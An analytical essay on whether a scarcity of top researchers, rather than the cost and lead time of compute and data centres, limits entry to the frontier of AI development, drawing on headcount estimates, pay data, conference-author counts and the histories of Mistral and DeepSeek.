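# Does a Shortage of Top Researchers Limit Entry to the AI Frontier?

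## The claim and what would make it true

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One common explanation is that only a few hundred researchers can lead the building of such a model, so only a few companies can ever do it. A rival explanation is the need for chips, buildings and electricity, which cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to put in place.

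### What building a frontier model takes

Developers make a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge dataset, in a single run on tens of thousands of chips or more. In post-training, the developer turns the model into a usable assistant by training it on example answers, ratings and tasks whose results a program can check. The work uses compute, researchers, know-how, data and money.

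Compute means chips and computing time. AI companies spend most of their compute budget on experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Smaller shares go to the final training run and to serving users.

Researchers decide which ideas to try, interpret the results and choose what goes into the big training run. Tülu 3, a post-training project at the nonprofit Ai2, is a modest-scale example. The team started from models that Meta had already pretrained. According to Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, more than 20 authors worked from mid-July to late November 2024, kept 100 to 600 chips in use throughout, and evaluated about 1,000 models and intermediate versions. They ran about 80% of their experiments on the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable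 numbers inside a model), and only a handful on the largest, with 405 billion, because results at small scale mostly carried over. A frontier developer works in a similar way but uses far more chips and also has to pretrain the base model.

Know-how is knowledge of what works. Developers publish some of it, and the rest stays with the people who did the work. Developers also have to collect and clean data, and increasingly to generate it. Interconnects describes this work as unglamorous and often the most useful. Money buys the other inputs, but a new researcher can start within months, while a large data centre takes years.

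### The premises of the scarcity claim

The claim that people are the limit rests on four premises:

1. A frontier team needs some minimum number of elite researchers, meaning people able to lead a major part of the work.
2. Few such people exist.
3. Nobody can train new ones quickly.
4. The existing ones do not spread across many teams.

If all four hold, few developers can exist at once. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the world has 300 elite researchers and each team needs at least 30. That is enough for ten teams. But if three companies hire 80 each, the remaining 60 researchers can form only two more teams, for a total of five. The number of possible developers therefore depends on how concentrated the researchers are as well as on how many there are.

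Industry leaders describe the core of a frontier team as small. On an earnings call in July 2025, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that frontier research calls for "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head", as The Stack reported. According to Interconnects, a company can easily add people who gather data or write evaluations, but adding people to the group that makes the final choices about a model's architecture and training data seems impossible, because those choices have to fit together. A small minimum team size is evidence against scarcity, although people often cite such remarks in support of it, because the fewer leaders a team needs, the more teams a given pool can staff.

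The minimum also depends on the task. Interconnects estimates that pushing the frontier takes about ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. Two to four focused engineers could apply the Tülu methods once they were public. Claims about how few people have the necessary skills tend not to separate these two tasks. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist repeats one technologist's guess that "maybe 100 people" know how to make a state-of-the-art model, then adds that the number has grown and that the scarce people are those who can extend the frontier. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive called the hiring contest a bet on a "medium-sized handful of people", and he was also speaking of future discoveries. A newcomer that only wants to come close to the frontier may not need any of these people.

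People usually argue that training new researchers is slow because doctorates take years. Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* (2025) adds that even fewer people have built the most advanced models. The second point is stronger because universities can enlarge their classes, but a person learns to run a frontier project mainly by working on one, and only companies with enough compute have such projects.

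The premise about spreading looks the weakest. Brookings itself mentions the people who quit OpenAI to found Anthropic and, later, Safe Superintelligence. Each departure moved researchers from an existing team to a new one, so a fixed pool of researchers can still support more developers.

The number of developers matters for safety because each can gain time on the others by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a game. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and disaster follows with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When no team knows any capability, even its own, the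 risk in equilibrium is 1 − µ/(en), provided µ is below en. With µ and e both at 1, that comes to 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Extra teams also raise the risk when everyone's capability is public, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own. In that case, with µ at 10 and e at 1, the risk is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because only weak teams reduce safety and a weak team seldom beats many others. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour merging teams in most situations. The model assumes that the first AI decides everything, which may not be so. The number of developers also matters because an agreement on safety is easier to reach and police among four companies than among forty. If a shortage of researchers does limit entry, it keeps that number low without any policy.

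### Necessary, scarce and binding

People who argue about talent often confuse three properties of an input. An input is *necessary* if a developer can produce nothing without it. It is *scarce* if buyers want more than there is, so they compete and its price rises. It is *binding* if more of it, with everything else unchanged, would let another developer reach the frontier. Office space, for example, is necessary but seldom scarce. Elite researchers are plainly necessary, and the bidding for them suggests that they are scarce, but a shortage of them limits entry only if they are also binding.

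A toy case shows the difference. Suppose that a full frontier effort takes 50 elite researchers and 100,000 chips, and that a developer's output is the smaller of two fractions, the share of the researchers it has and the share of the chips:

output = min(researchers / 50, chips / 100,000)

| Newcomer | Researchers | Chips | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 20,000 | 0.2 |
| With twice the researchers | 80 | 20,000 | 0.2 |
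| With twice the chips | 40 | 40,000 | 0.4 |
| With five times the chips | 40 | 100,000 | 0.8 |

Doubling the number of researchers doesn't raise output, because the team is short of chips. In the last row, the newcomer has all the chips it can use, so only more researchers would raise its output. A Stanford course page applies the same rule to the supply of compute, with chip production growing 45% a year, networking 35%, memory bandwidth 28% and energy capacity 15%. The total then grows at 15%, because energy is the binding input.

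Different inputs can therefore limit different developers at the same time. A company with a million idle chips would gain a great deal from one more good research leader and would pay a lot to hire one, while a start-up with a few hundred chips might gain almost nothing from the same person. So high pay at rich companies is good evidence that a shortage of researchers limits those companies, but weaker evidence that it limits entry.

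Tülu 3 was on the poor side of that divide. Interconnects names available compute as the biggest bottleneck on such projects, followed by a lack of people willing to do tedious data experiments, who need not be top researchers. This account comes from a project with a few hundred chips, and a company with a thousand times as many could well have the opposite problem.

The strict minimum rule overstates the constraint, because clever researchers can get by with fewer chips, and extra chips can make up for some mediocre ideas. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces the other. Unless this elasticity is high, each researcher added to a team short of compute contributes less than the last.

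### Getting close once and staying close

A developer enters the frontier in a weak sense if it releases one model close to the best of its day, and in a strong sense, called sustained entry, if it stays close over several generations. The requirements differ because the frontier moves. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a data centre that matched the largest when it opened would have a quarter of the largest one's capacity fourteen months later.

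Researchers measure how close a developer is to the AI frontier by combining many benchmarks into one score, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. According to Epoch AI, the top score on this index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. A developer's distance from the leaders can be measured as the gap in points on a given day or as the number of months since the leaders had that developer's current score.

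In April 2026, for instance, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone can download. It scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data, 6.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out three days later and scored 158.2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored higher than Kimi in November 2025, so Kimi was about five months behind. These estimates are quite uncertain, and the confidence intervals for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 overlap.

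A gap in points does not convert reliably into a lag in months. Over the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, that would be almost seven months, but the measured lag was four. Progress comes in jumps, so a recent jump by the leaders opens a wide gap in points even when the other models are only a few months behind.

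How far a developer trails the frontier also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag of open models at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see and so cannot tune for. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the lag in computer security was 6 to 7 months in October 2026. The gap also changes over time. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but the gap has ranged from four months to fourteen. A single good score is therefore weak evidence of sustained entry, because the same developer may appear to be behind on another test or in another month.

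### Data centres as the barrier

The rival view is that the shortage of researchers hardly matters, because large data centres cost so much and take so long to build that most newcomers already cannot enter. Their size is usually measured against a one-gigawatt site, which has enough power for around a million American homes.

Estimates of the price of a gigawatt of data center capacity differ, partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing equipment. The figure is nearer $30 billion per gigawatt when power for the whole facility, including cooling, is counted. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of about $35 billion from the analysts at Bernstein and $50–60 billion from the chip maker Nvidia. OpenAI's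 Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, fits the lower end. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives its cost as $32 billion, with around two years of construction and a few thousand workers. In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt of servers costs about $8.5 billion a year, including running costs and the upfront cost spread over the life of the equipment, or $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years.

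Money does not remove the wait. Among the sites that Epoch AI tracks, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. More generally, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year between planning a model and deploying it, on Epoch AI's estimates:

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
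| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

There are exceptions to these delays, such as the first Colossus data centre, which Elon Musk's company xAI finished in 122 days. Still, the delays are the best argument for the rival view. If a brilliant small team found a much better way to train models, established companies could copy the method and run it on chips they already have while the team was still waiting for its data centre. The team's talent would then help it for a few months but not secure it a lasting place at the frontier.

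Sources disagree on whether capital is short. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from companies that rent out chips, called capital the main bottleneck in the build-out. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes the opposite, based on the case of Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion programme in November 2025 on annualised revenue of less than $9 billion. Lenders then put up nearly that much, but the chip supplier Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of the debt, and Google backed much of the rest. Lenders did take $4.5 billion of Anthropic's risk without Broadcom's guarantee, but they charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion. An unknown company has neither Anthropic's revenue nor its guarantors, so a lack of finance can still keep newcomers out even though it no longer holds back Anthropic.

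A newcomer can rent compute instead of building data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, and the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Renting chips for a training run of around 10²⁴ operations costs tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI notes that this is the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. The rental cost excludes the experiments beforehand, but it is far less than $30 billion. The gigawatt figures matter mostly for staying at the frontier. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and a rival that wants to keep pace has to rent or build compute on that scale every year.

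## How scarce the researchers are, by headcount and by pay

Nobody keeps a list of the people who can lead frontier model development. The numbers people quote come from a few interviews with executives and recruiters, who each had a different kind of person in mind.

### Where the small numbers come from

In December 2024 the journalist Alex Heath asked Naveen Rao, then head of AI at the software company Databricks, whether there were fewer than 1,000 researchers who could build a new frontier model. Rao said yes, and added that this was why companies fought so hard over them, according to The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024). Heath suggested the number, and Rao did not explain how he would count. Rao did know the market, because he was recruiting against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta at the time.

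In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, Heath put much the same question in August 2025 to David Luan, who then ran a research lab at Amazon and had earlier led research and engineering at OpenAI. Luan said he would trust probably fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget to train a frontier model. Another 500 or so, he said, would be extremely valuable on a project that already had enough of the 150. These numbers add up to about 650, and Luan agreed when Heath remarked that the total was still fewer than 1,000. Heath introduced both figures of 1,000, so they are weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

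The 150 are people Luan would trust with such a budget, whether or not they have ever had one. But he values them for what they learned from earlier training attempts, which they could make only at a company with a great many chips. His figure therefore depends partly on how many people had access to large amounts of compute before 2025. It would presumably be higher if more companies had owned big clusters in those years.

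A recruiter called York told the technology outlet 36Kr in September 2026 that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining. The article, reprinted by 华尔街见闻 as *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, also quotes a recruiter inside ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, who said its list had a few hundred names when it began to pursue core researchers in 2024. According to the article, the numbers are small because only a few companies have the chips and data for a training run on 10,000 chips, and few people at those companies get to direct one. Luan's answer suggests the same reason.

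These figures don't all use the same definition. If 200 people in China alone can lead pretraining, then Luan's figure of 150 worldwide must reflect a stricter standard, such as the ability to run the entire project. Recruiters for Chinese companies also tell researchers at OpenAI that they are among several hundred top people at the company. The recruiters have a reason to flatter them, but the researchers know their colleagues and would notice a wild exaggeration.

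### Counting conference authors

*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment think tank in September 2026, counts everyone with a paper at the 2025 session of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang found 25,677 authors on 5,823 papers and traced the careers of about 40% of these researchers from first degree to current employer. The career histories come from OpenReview, the site that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own details. Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026) explains that AI coding tools helped process the records and people checked the results.

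The count shows that China and the United States changed places within three years. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the shares to one decimal place:

| Where the researchers work | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |

Ma and Yang traced exactly 10,280 researchers, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a summary of Ma's Washington Post article. The 2025 shares therefore amount to about 4,170 people in China and 3,520 in the United States. If the authors they could not trace are spread across countries in the same proportions, the totals are about 10,400 and 8,800.

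Part of the shift may come from the method, because the 2022 edition used a much smaller random sample, while the new one covers the authors with full career histories, who may differ from the rest. But the rise in China's share is too large to be only an effect of the method. It also fits with the finding that 69% of the researchers who took their first degree in China now work there, up from 57% in 2022. Among the traced researchers, the United States still had a net gain of 2,145 from migration, while China had a net loss of 1,729.

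A bigger problem is that writing a NeurIPS paper and leading a frontier project take different skills. The conference covers everything from model compression to learning theory, and many of its authors have never worked on a large training run. People who do work on them may publish little, because their employers keep the methods secret. Google was the top employer in the 2022 count and Peking University was in 2025, which could mean that talent moved or that companies published less. The Carnegie Endowment calls NeurIPS authors the "Navy Seals" of the field, but they outnumber Rao's pool by at least 25 to 1 and Luan's strictest pool by 170 to 1.

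Looser definitions of a researcher also change the comparison between China and the United States. 凤凰网, citing the data company Digital Science, reports 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. The ratio among the NeurIPS authors is 1.2 to 1.

The count shows that developers could recruit and train leaders from a pool of tens of thousands of people, split between two large labour markets with limited movement between them. High pay offers in California do not leave Beijing short of researchers, as they might have when more Chinese graduates moved abroad.

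### How many teams the pool could staff

By one count, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had a core team of 31. Dividing each estimate of the pool by 31 gives the most developers that pool could staff. The last column repeats the calculation for a core team of ten.

| Pool | Size | Teams of 31 | Teams of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People Luan would trust with a giant compute budget | Under 150 | About 5 at most | 15 |
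| People in China who can lead large-scale pretraining (York) | About 200 | 6 | 20 |
| Luan's 150 plus 500 strong contributors | About 650 | About 21 | 65 |
| People who can build a frontier model (Rao) | Under 1,000 | About 32 at most | 100 |
| NeurIPS 2025 authors | 25,677 | 828 | 2,567 |

The scarcity claim is close to true if there are enough top researchers for only 5 core teams, but enough for 32 would leave room for many more developers than exist today. The number depends on what a core team consists of, so this calculation cannot settle the question.

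Dividing 150 by 31 is surely too pessimistic. It assumes that each of the 31 could be trusted to run the entire project, whereas most members of a core team do one part of it well. Luan recommends surrounding junior people with "a couple of folks" who have been through earlier training attempts. He also compares a frontier team to a sports team, which would rather have ten of the best players than a hundred average ones. With ten such people per team, his 150 could staff 15 developers. For teams of 31, it makes more sense to use his wider pool of 650, which could staff about 21 developers.

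Pay can be used as a rough check on York's figure of 200. According to a recruiter in the 36Kr article, each large Chinese AI company has 10 to 20 people who earn more than 10 million yuan a year and whose moves the whole industry follows. If those are the people York had in mind, 200 could be enough for 10 to 20 companies in China alone.

All these results are upper limits, because companies hoard researchers. A ByteDance employee told 36Kr that its model group, Seed, keeps two teams of similar ability in its core research areas, so that one can take over if a rival hires the other. If every developer did the same, the number of possible developers would halve. But hoarding has not stopped people from leaving, and Seed lost nearly 70 key technical staff in one year. In the interview where he agreed to the figure of 1,000, Rao also said that Meta had started years after OpenAI and basically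 caught up, and that xAI had caught up extremely fast.

Having few developers may also limit the number of experienced people. Luan, too, thinks a frontier project works best with a small team, so only a few people can get the experience that would put them among the 150. If so, another five well-funded developers would at first hire from the existing pool, then enlarge it within a few years.

### How fast newcomers learn

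Luan told Heath that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier. He found it odd that so few people knew what they were doing when it could be learned so quickly. He thought newcomers could advance this fast because, after four or five questions, they reach one that nobody can answer and can then become the world's expert on it.

Luan's account is much better evidence of how quickly a person can learn than of how many will, because he was describing people who had succeeded and did not say how many others had spent the same four years without succeeding. He also attached conditions, including the right colleagues and the right problems, which in practice means a place at a company with chips. Still, three or four years is much shorter than a typical professor's career. It is also close to the one to 3.6 years that a one-gigawatt data centre takes to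 build, so a company that started training researchers and building a data centre on the same day could have the researchers not long after the data centre, provided it rented chips for them to learn on in the meantime.

Suppose, as an illustration, that 650 people can do the work and that each brings one newcomer up to the same level every four years. The pool then doubles in four years, which is growth of 19% a year. University figures look much less encouraging. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, which the White House produced under President Biden, compares the growth of American job postings for AI software with that of relevant degrees between 2015 and 2022:

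| | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| Job postings | 31.7% |
| Bachelor's degrees | 8.2% |
| Master's degrees | 8.5% |
| Doctorates | 2.9% |

Frontier developers also recruit people without new AI PhDs, so the count of AI doctorates is only a partial measure of supply. Many people switch from other fields, and the Council stresses that the number of AI workers is fixed only in the very short run. American universities awarded 205 doctorates in "artificial intelligence" in 2022, but they awarded another 1,484 in computer science and thousands more in subjects such as mathematics. The job postings cover all kinds of AI software work, most of it far from the frontier. The figures show that demand outran supply across the industry, but they are weak evidence about research leaders.

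Employers act as if they can train people. Luan, in *Amazon opens new AI lab in San Francisco*, advertised for a few dozen people and invited candidates from physics, mathematics and quantitative finance "regardless of experience level". In China, *毕业年薪百万，大厂抢人大战* (杨, 2026) gives an intern's view of a model team on which master's students were the largest group, followed by undergraduates. The youngest member, a second-year undergraduate, had never trained a large model, so his colleagues taught him the training process and research methods. A 16-year-old from Shenzhen joined Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, and became joint first author of a paper on the architecture of large models.

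Rao disagrees about the best researchers. He thinks the supply of people who build and manage infrastructure is growing, but that looking for a top-tier researcher is "like looking for LeBron James", because few people can do the work. If he is right, more training places would produce more competent researchers but hardly any more top-tier ones. Companies' hiring of inexperienced students fits both opinions. They believe they can teach the skills, but they compete for medallists from programming olympiads, which suggests they think only some people can learn them well enough.

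The most acute shortage with a number attached is among the engineers who keep large computing systems running. A report by the Chinese recruitment platform Maimai, which 杨 cites, found 0.26 candidates per vacancy for these engineers, or about four jobs for each person. They are essential to a big training run, but they are not the few hundred research leaders whom the scarcity claim is about, and other parts of the software industry employ people with similar skills.

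### What companies pay

Individual pay packages are private, so the highest figures come from recruiters, leaks and rivals. Palazzolo reported in *The AI Talent Wars Heat Up; The Bankers Banking on AI Deals* that OpenAI was promising researchers $5 million to $10 million a year, mostly in stock. *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, later put star researchers' packages in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

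The best-known figure comes from an interested party. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. According to the website Neuron Makers, Meta also offered the researcher Andrew Tulloch more than $1 billion, which he turned down. Meta disputed the amount, and a refused offer is weak evidence of the market price because no one has paid it.

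Chinese packages are lower, but they have risen quickly. The 36Kr article describes the pay scale at large model developers as follows, with dollar amounts at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar:

| Group | How many | Yearly package | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| The very top | A few per model team | Over 100 million yuan | Over $15 million |
| Well-known leaders | 10–20 per large company | Over 10 million yuan | Over $1.5 million |
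| Best new graduates | Dozens per company | 5 million yuan or more | $740,000 or more |
| Front-line researchers | The largest group | 2–3 million yuan | $290,000–440,000 |

Guo Daya, who is in the top row, joined ByteDance's Seed in April 2026 for a reported total of more than 100 million yuan, according to 虎嗅网's *大厂疯抢AI人* (2026). Alibaba had offered to put him in charge of its post-training. Graduates' pay has risen fastest. 虎嗅网's *实习生，月入12万* (2026) reports that ByteDance's scheme for top graduates paid about 1.5 million yuan in 2024, 3 to 5 million in 2025 and up to 6 million for some core posts in 2026.

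Most members of a research team are neither stars nor prizewinning graduates. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earned around $350,000 a year. Their counterparts at DeepSeek earned 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month, or between $100,000 and $200,000 a year with two extra monthly payments. Even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living, the American companies paid about twice as much, yet DeepSeek had stayed near the frontier.

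That discount has started to shrink. By July 2026 DeepSeek had raised 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first funding round and planned to at least double the size of every department. It was offering 5,500 yuan a day to an intern from Tsinghua University's Yao Class, which admits a few dozen students a year. That comes to 121,000 yuan for a month of 22 working days, more than the junior researchers in Epoch AI's estimate earn. Such students are exceptional, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. But DeepSeek's pay rose after it raised the money, although China presumably had at least as many able students in July as in April.

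Companies also buy whole teams through acqui-hires, in which the buyer wants the staff more than the business. In June 2024, Amazon hired Luan and other employees of his start-up Adept and licensed its technology, according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*. Prices for AI companies with sought-after staff have climbed from the $1.3 billion that Databricks paid for Rao's company MosaicML in 2023 to the $8.2 billion that the chip maker AMD paid in 2026 for World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded. Meta's 49% stake in the data company Scale AI cost about $14.3 billion, according to Neuron Makers' *The Talent War*. The buyers in these deals also obtained software, data, customers or a share of future profits, so dividing the price by the number of staff would overstate what each person was worth.

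### What high pay shows

High pay shows that researchers are scarce, but not whether the cause is low supply or high demand. The recent rises point mainly to demand. ByteDance's top offer to graduates quadrupled in two years, while Chinese universities kept producing graduates and companies kept training them.

Demand for researchers grew because companies had more compute for each one to make more efficient. Suppose an idea lets a developer get the same results with 1% less compute. It saves $100 million a year at a company that spends $10 billion a year on compute, and $500,000 at a start-up that spends $50 million. The same researcher is therefore worth 200 times as much to the larger company. Rao told Heath about a programmer from one of his earlier companies who went to OpenAI and wrote code that runs whenever one of its models produces an answer. Rao put the saving at $4 billion.

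Researchers can also prevent waste. According to the 36Kr article, a complete experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, sometimes more than 100 million, so a wrong decision about method can cost more than several researchers earn in a year. Luan called the pay "totally rational" given how few experienced people there are. His argument holds for a company that has already bought the chips, but not necessarily for a newcomer with few chips.

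Competition between established companies then sets the level of pay. If one incumbent values a researcher at $100 million, another at $80 million and a newcomer at $5 million, the first incumbent has to pay slightly more than $80 million, with or without the newcomer. So a record pay package may reflect only how much two rich companies value the same person.

The newcomer loses this auction, but most capable researchers do not attract such bids. If they all did, high pay would keep the newcomer out. A core team of 31 would cost about $11 million a year at the $350,000 that OpenAI and Anthropic pay their junior scientists, and about $6 million at the top of DeepSeek's earlier range. Adding a few experienced leaders would probably more than double the cost, and they are the people to whom a newcomer has to offer something other than cash.

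A company trying to enter the frontier can often attract top researchers. Recruiters for Chinese companies promise OpenAI researchers, each now one of hundreds, that they will lead an entire model effort. Founders can offer shares, and top researchers' high market value helps their companies raise money. Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was worth $32 billion in April 2025 without having released a product, according to Neuron Makers. Liu Yu, a former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime, had managed a training effort on more than 4,000 chips. When he left to start a company, so many investors approached him that he turned most of them away.

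Rivalry between incumbents can create new developers. An employee of a large Chinese company told 36Kr that the company had identified the ten most important people at ByteDance's Seed and was trying to hire each of them. If someone refused, the company encouraged them to found a start-up and offered to help find investors, since either outcome would weaken ByteDance. 36Kr did not report how many start-ups began this way.

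How pay compares with the cost of compute depends on the kind of entry. TBPN's *Sequoia's David Cahn on the AI talent arms race* (2025) described Meta as assembling a team of 50 while top companies offered bonuses of $100 million. If all 50 received that much, the bonuses would total $5 billion, between a ninth and a sixth of the $30–44 billion cost of a one-gigawatt site, so a company that can afford the site can also afford the team. Spread over four years, the bonuses would cost $1.25 billion a year, compared with about $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt of servers.

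For a developer that only wants to come close to the frontier once, star salaries would be a larger obstacle than the cost of chips, which it can rent, if the work required stars. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report puts the final training run at about $5.6 million, at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, so a single $100 million pay package would have covered that run almost 18 times. Salaries also used to take a larger share of the leaders' budgets. The Council of Economic Advisers put labour at 29–49% of frontier developers' total costs when it still described the price of training one model as possibly more than $100 million.

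### Compute as a reason to join

Luan's own move shows how a shortage of compute can cause a company to lose researchers. Adept had raised $450 million, a very large sum at the time, but he concluded that a company needed frontier-scale compute to stay at the frontier of AI. He told Heath that four crucial research problems remained and that each would take a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. Without such clusters, Adept would have had to sell small models or help customers use other companies' models, and neither appealed to him. So he took most of its technical team to Amazon, which could pay for the clusters.

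Once there, he recruited others with the same argument. Amazon promised applicants to his lab a lean team that would "maximize the amount of compute per person". 杨 reports that students at conferences in China go to dinners hosted by AI companies partly to find out how much compute each company has. Zhou, the intern, wanted to join a team that builds base models because those teams have the best chips and the most important models, and because employers later pay extra for the experience.

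虎嗅网 reports that top researchers usually care more about compute and data, technical direction and the quality of their direct manager than about pay. Guo chose ByteDance for its technical direction, because the company had given priority to AI agents, his speciality. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, from August 2026, also lists access to computing power among researchers' priorities, along with influence over what a company builds and freedom to choose an approach. It reports that Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Access to compute can hardly explain these moves, since Google was not short of chips.

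All of this is testimony, and people who change jobs may prefer to talk about chips rather than money. Nobody in these accounts measured how much pay a researcher would give up for more compute. But if the preference for compute is real, a start-up that complains of a talent shortage may have plenty of suitable candidates who turn it down because it has too few chips. Such a company would gain little from a larger pool of researchers, but more chips would speed up its work and help it hire.

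Researchers probably insist on much less compute than the leaders have. According to the 36Kr article, many young Chinese researchers lean towards start-ups such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, where they hope to take part in the core training of a leading model. Yet Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined.

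## How Mistral and DeepSeek entered with small teams

Mistral and DeepSeek both started in the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, and both had far fewer staff than the companies they hoped to catch up with. Mistral's founders had built large models at DeepMind and Meta, but the company owned no chips. DeepSeek had about 10,000 chips and hired mainly recent graduates. DeepSeek came closer to the frontier, which suggests that experienced researchers are not the main thing newcomers lack. This evidence is inconclusive because it covers only two companies, which also differed in country, customers and funding.

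### Mistral: experienced founders and rented chips

Arthur Mensch left DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta, to found Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch had co-written DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which showed how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more data. Lample and Lacroix had worked on LLaMA, Meta's family of language models. Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, before it had a product. The investors were paying for the founders' experience, which fits the claim that such people are scarce.

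Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. The paper on it has 18 authors, four of whom also co-wrote the first LLaMA paper, which had 14 authors. Mistral rented chips from the cloud company CoreWeave and had help from the operators of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. With 7 billion parameters, the model beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark in the paper. It was an excellent small model but far weaker than GPT-4.

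| Model | Release | How it compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Better than Llama 2 13B |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | About level with GPT-3.5, from November 2022 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 81.2% on the knowledge test MMLU; GPT-4 had scored 86.4% in March 2023 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 84.0% on MMLU; about level with GPT-4o at writing code |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Sixth among open-weight models in the user ratings of LMArena |
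| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | A trillion parameters, open weights |

Mixtral was among the best open-weight models of its time, and Large 2 came close to the frontier in coding. But Mistral has never had a model that matched the leaders in every area. The Next Web's report on the release of Large 4 gave the model's parameter count, which does not show how far it is from the frontier.

Mistral worked with modest sums. Mensch told The Wall Street Journal that the first Mistral Large cost less than €20 million to train. By September 2025 the company had raised about €2.8 billion in four rounds, around a tenth of the lowest cost estimate for a one-gigawatt data centre. It trained Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips.

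The founders' experience helped them produce a good small model in only five months on rented chips, but it did not get them to the frontier in the following three years. The most obvious explanation is limited compute. Another is that Mistral put much of its effort into compact models and custom work for European companies and governments, which a developer aiming only at the frontier might have left to others.

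### DeepSeek: the chips came first

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses computer models to trade. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), an interview with the fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, traces its chip purchases. High-Flyer had 100 chips in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. Its first large cluster cost about 200 million yuan and held 1,100 chips. The second, in 2021, cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) and held around 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Liang said trading alone would have needed only a few chips, and that the fund bought the rest largely out of curiosity about what AI could do.

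In May 2023, High-Flyer announced DeepSeek as a separate company. High-Flyer was then one of at most five companies in China with over 10,000 such chips, and most of the others were giants such as Baidu. The United States had restricted sales of the A100 to China in October 2022, so a Chinese start-up founded in 2023 could not legally buy the chips High-Flyer already had. Fortune (2025) calls High-Flyer's early purchase critical.

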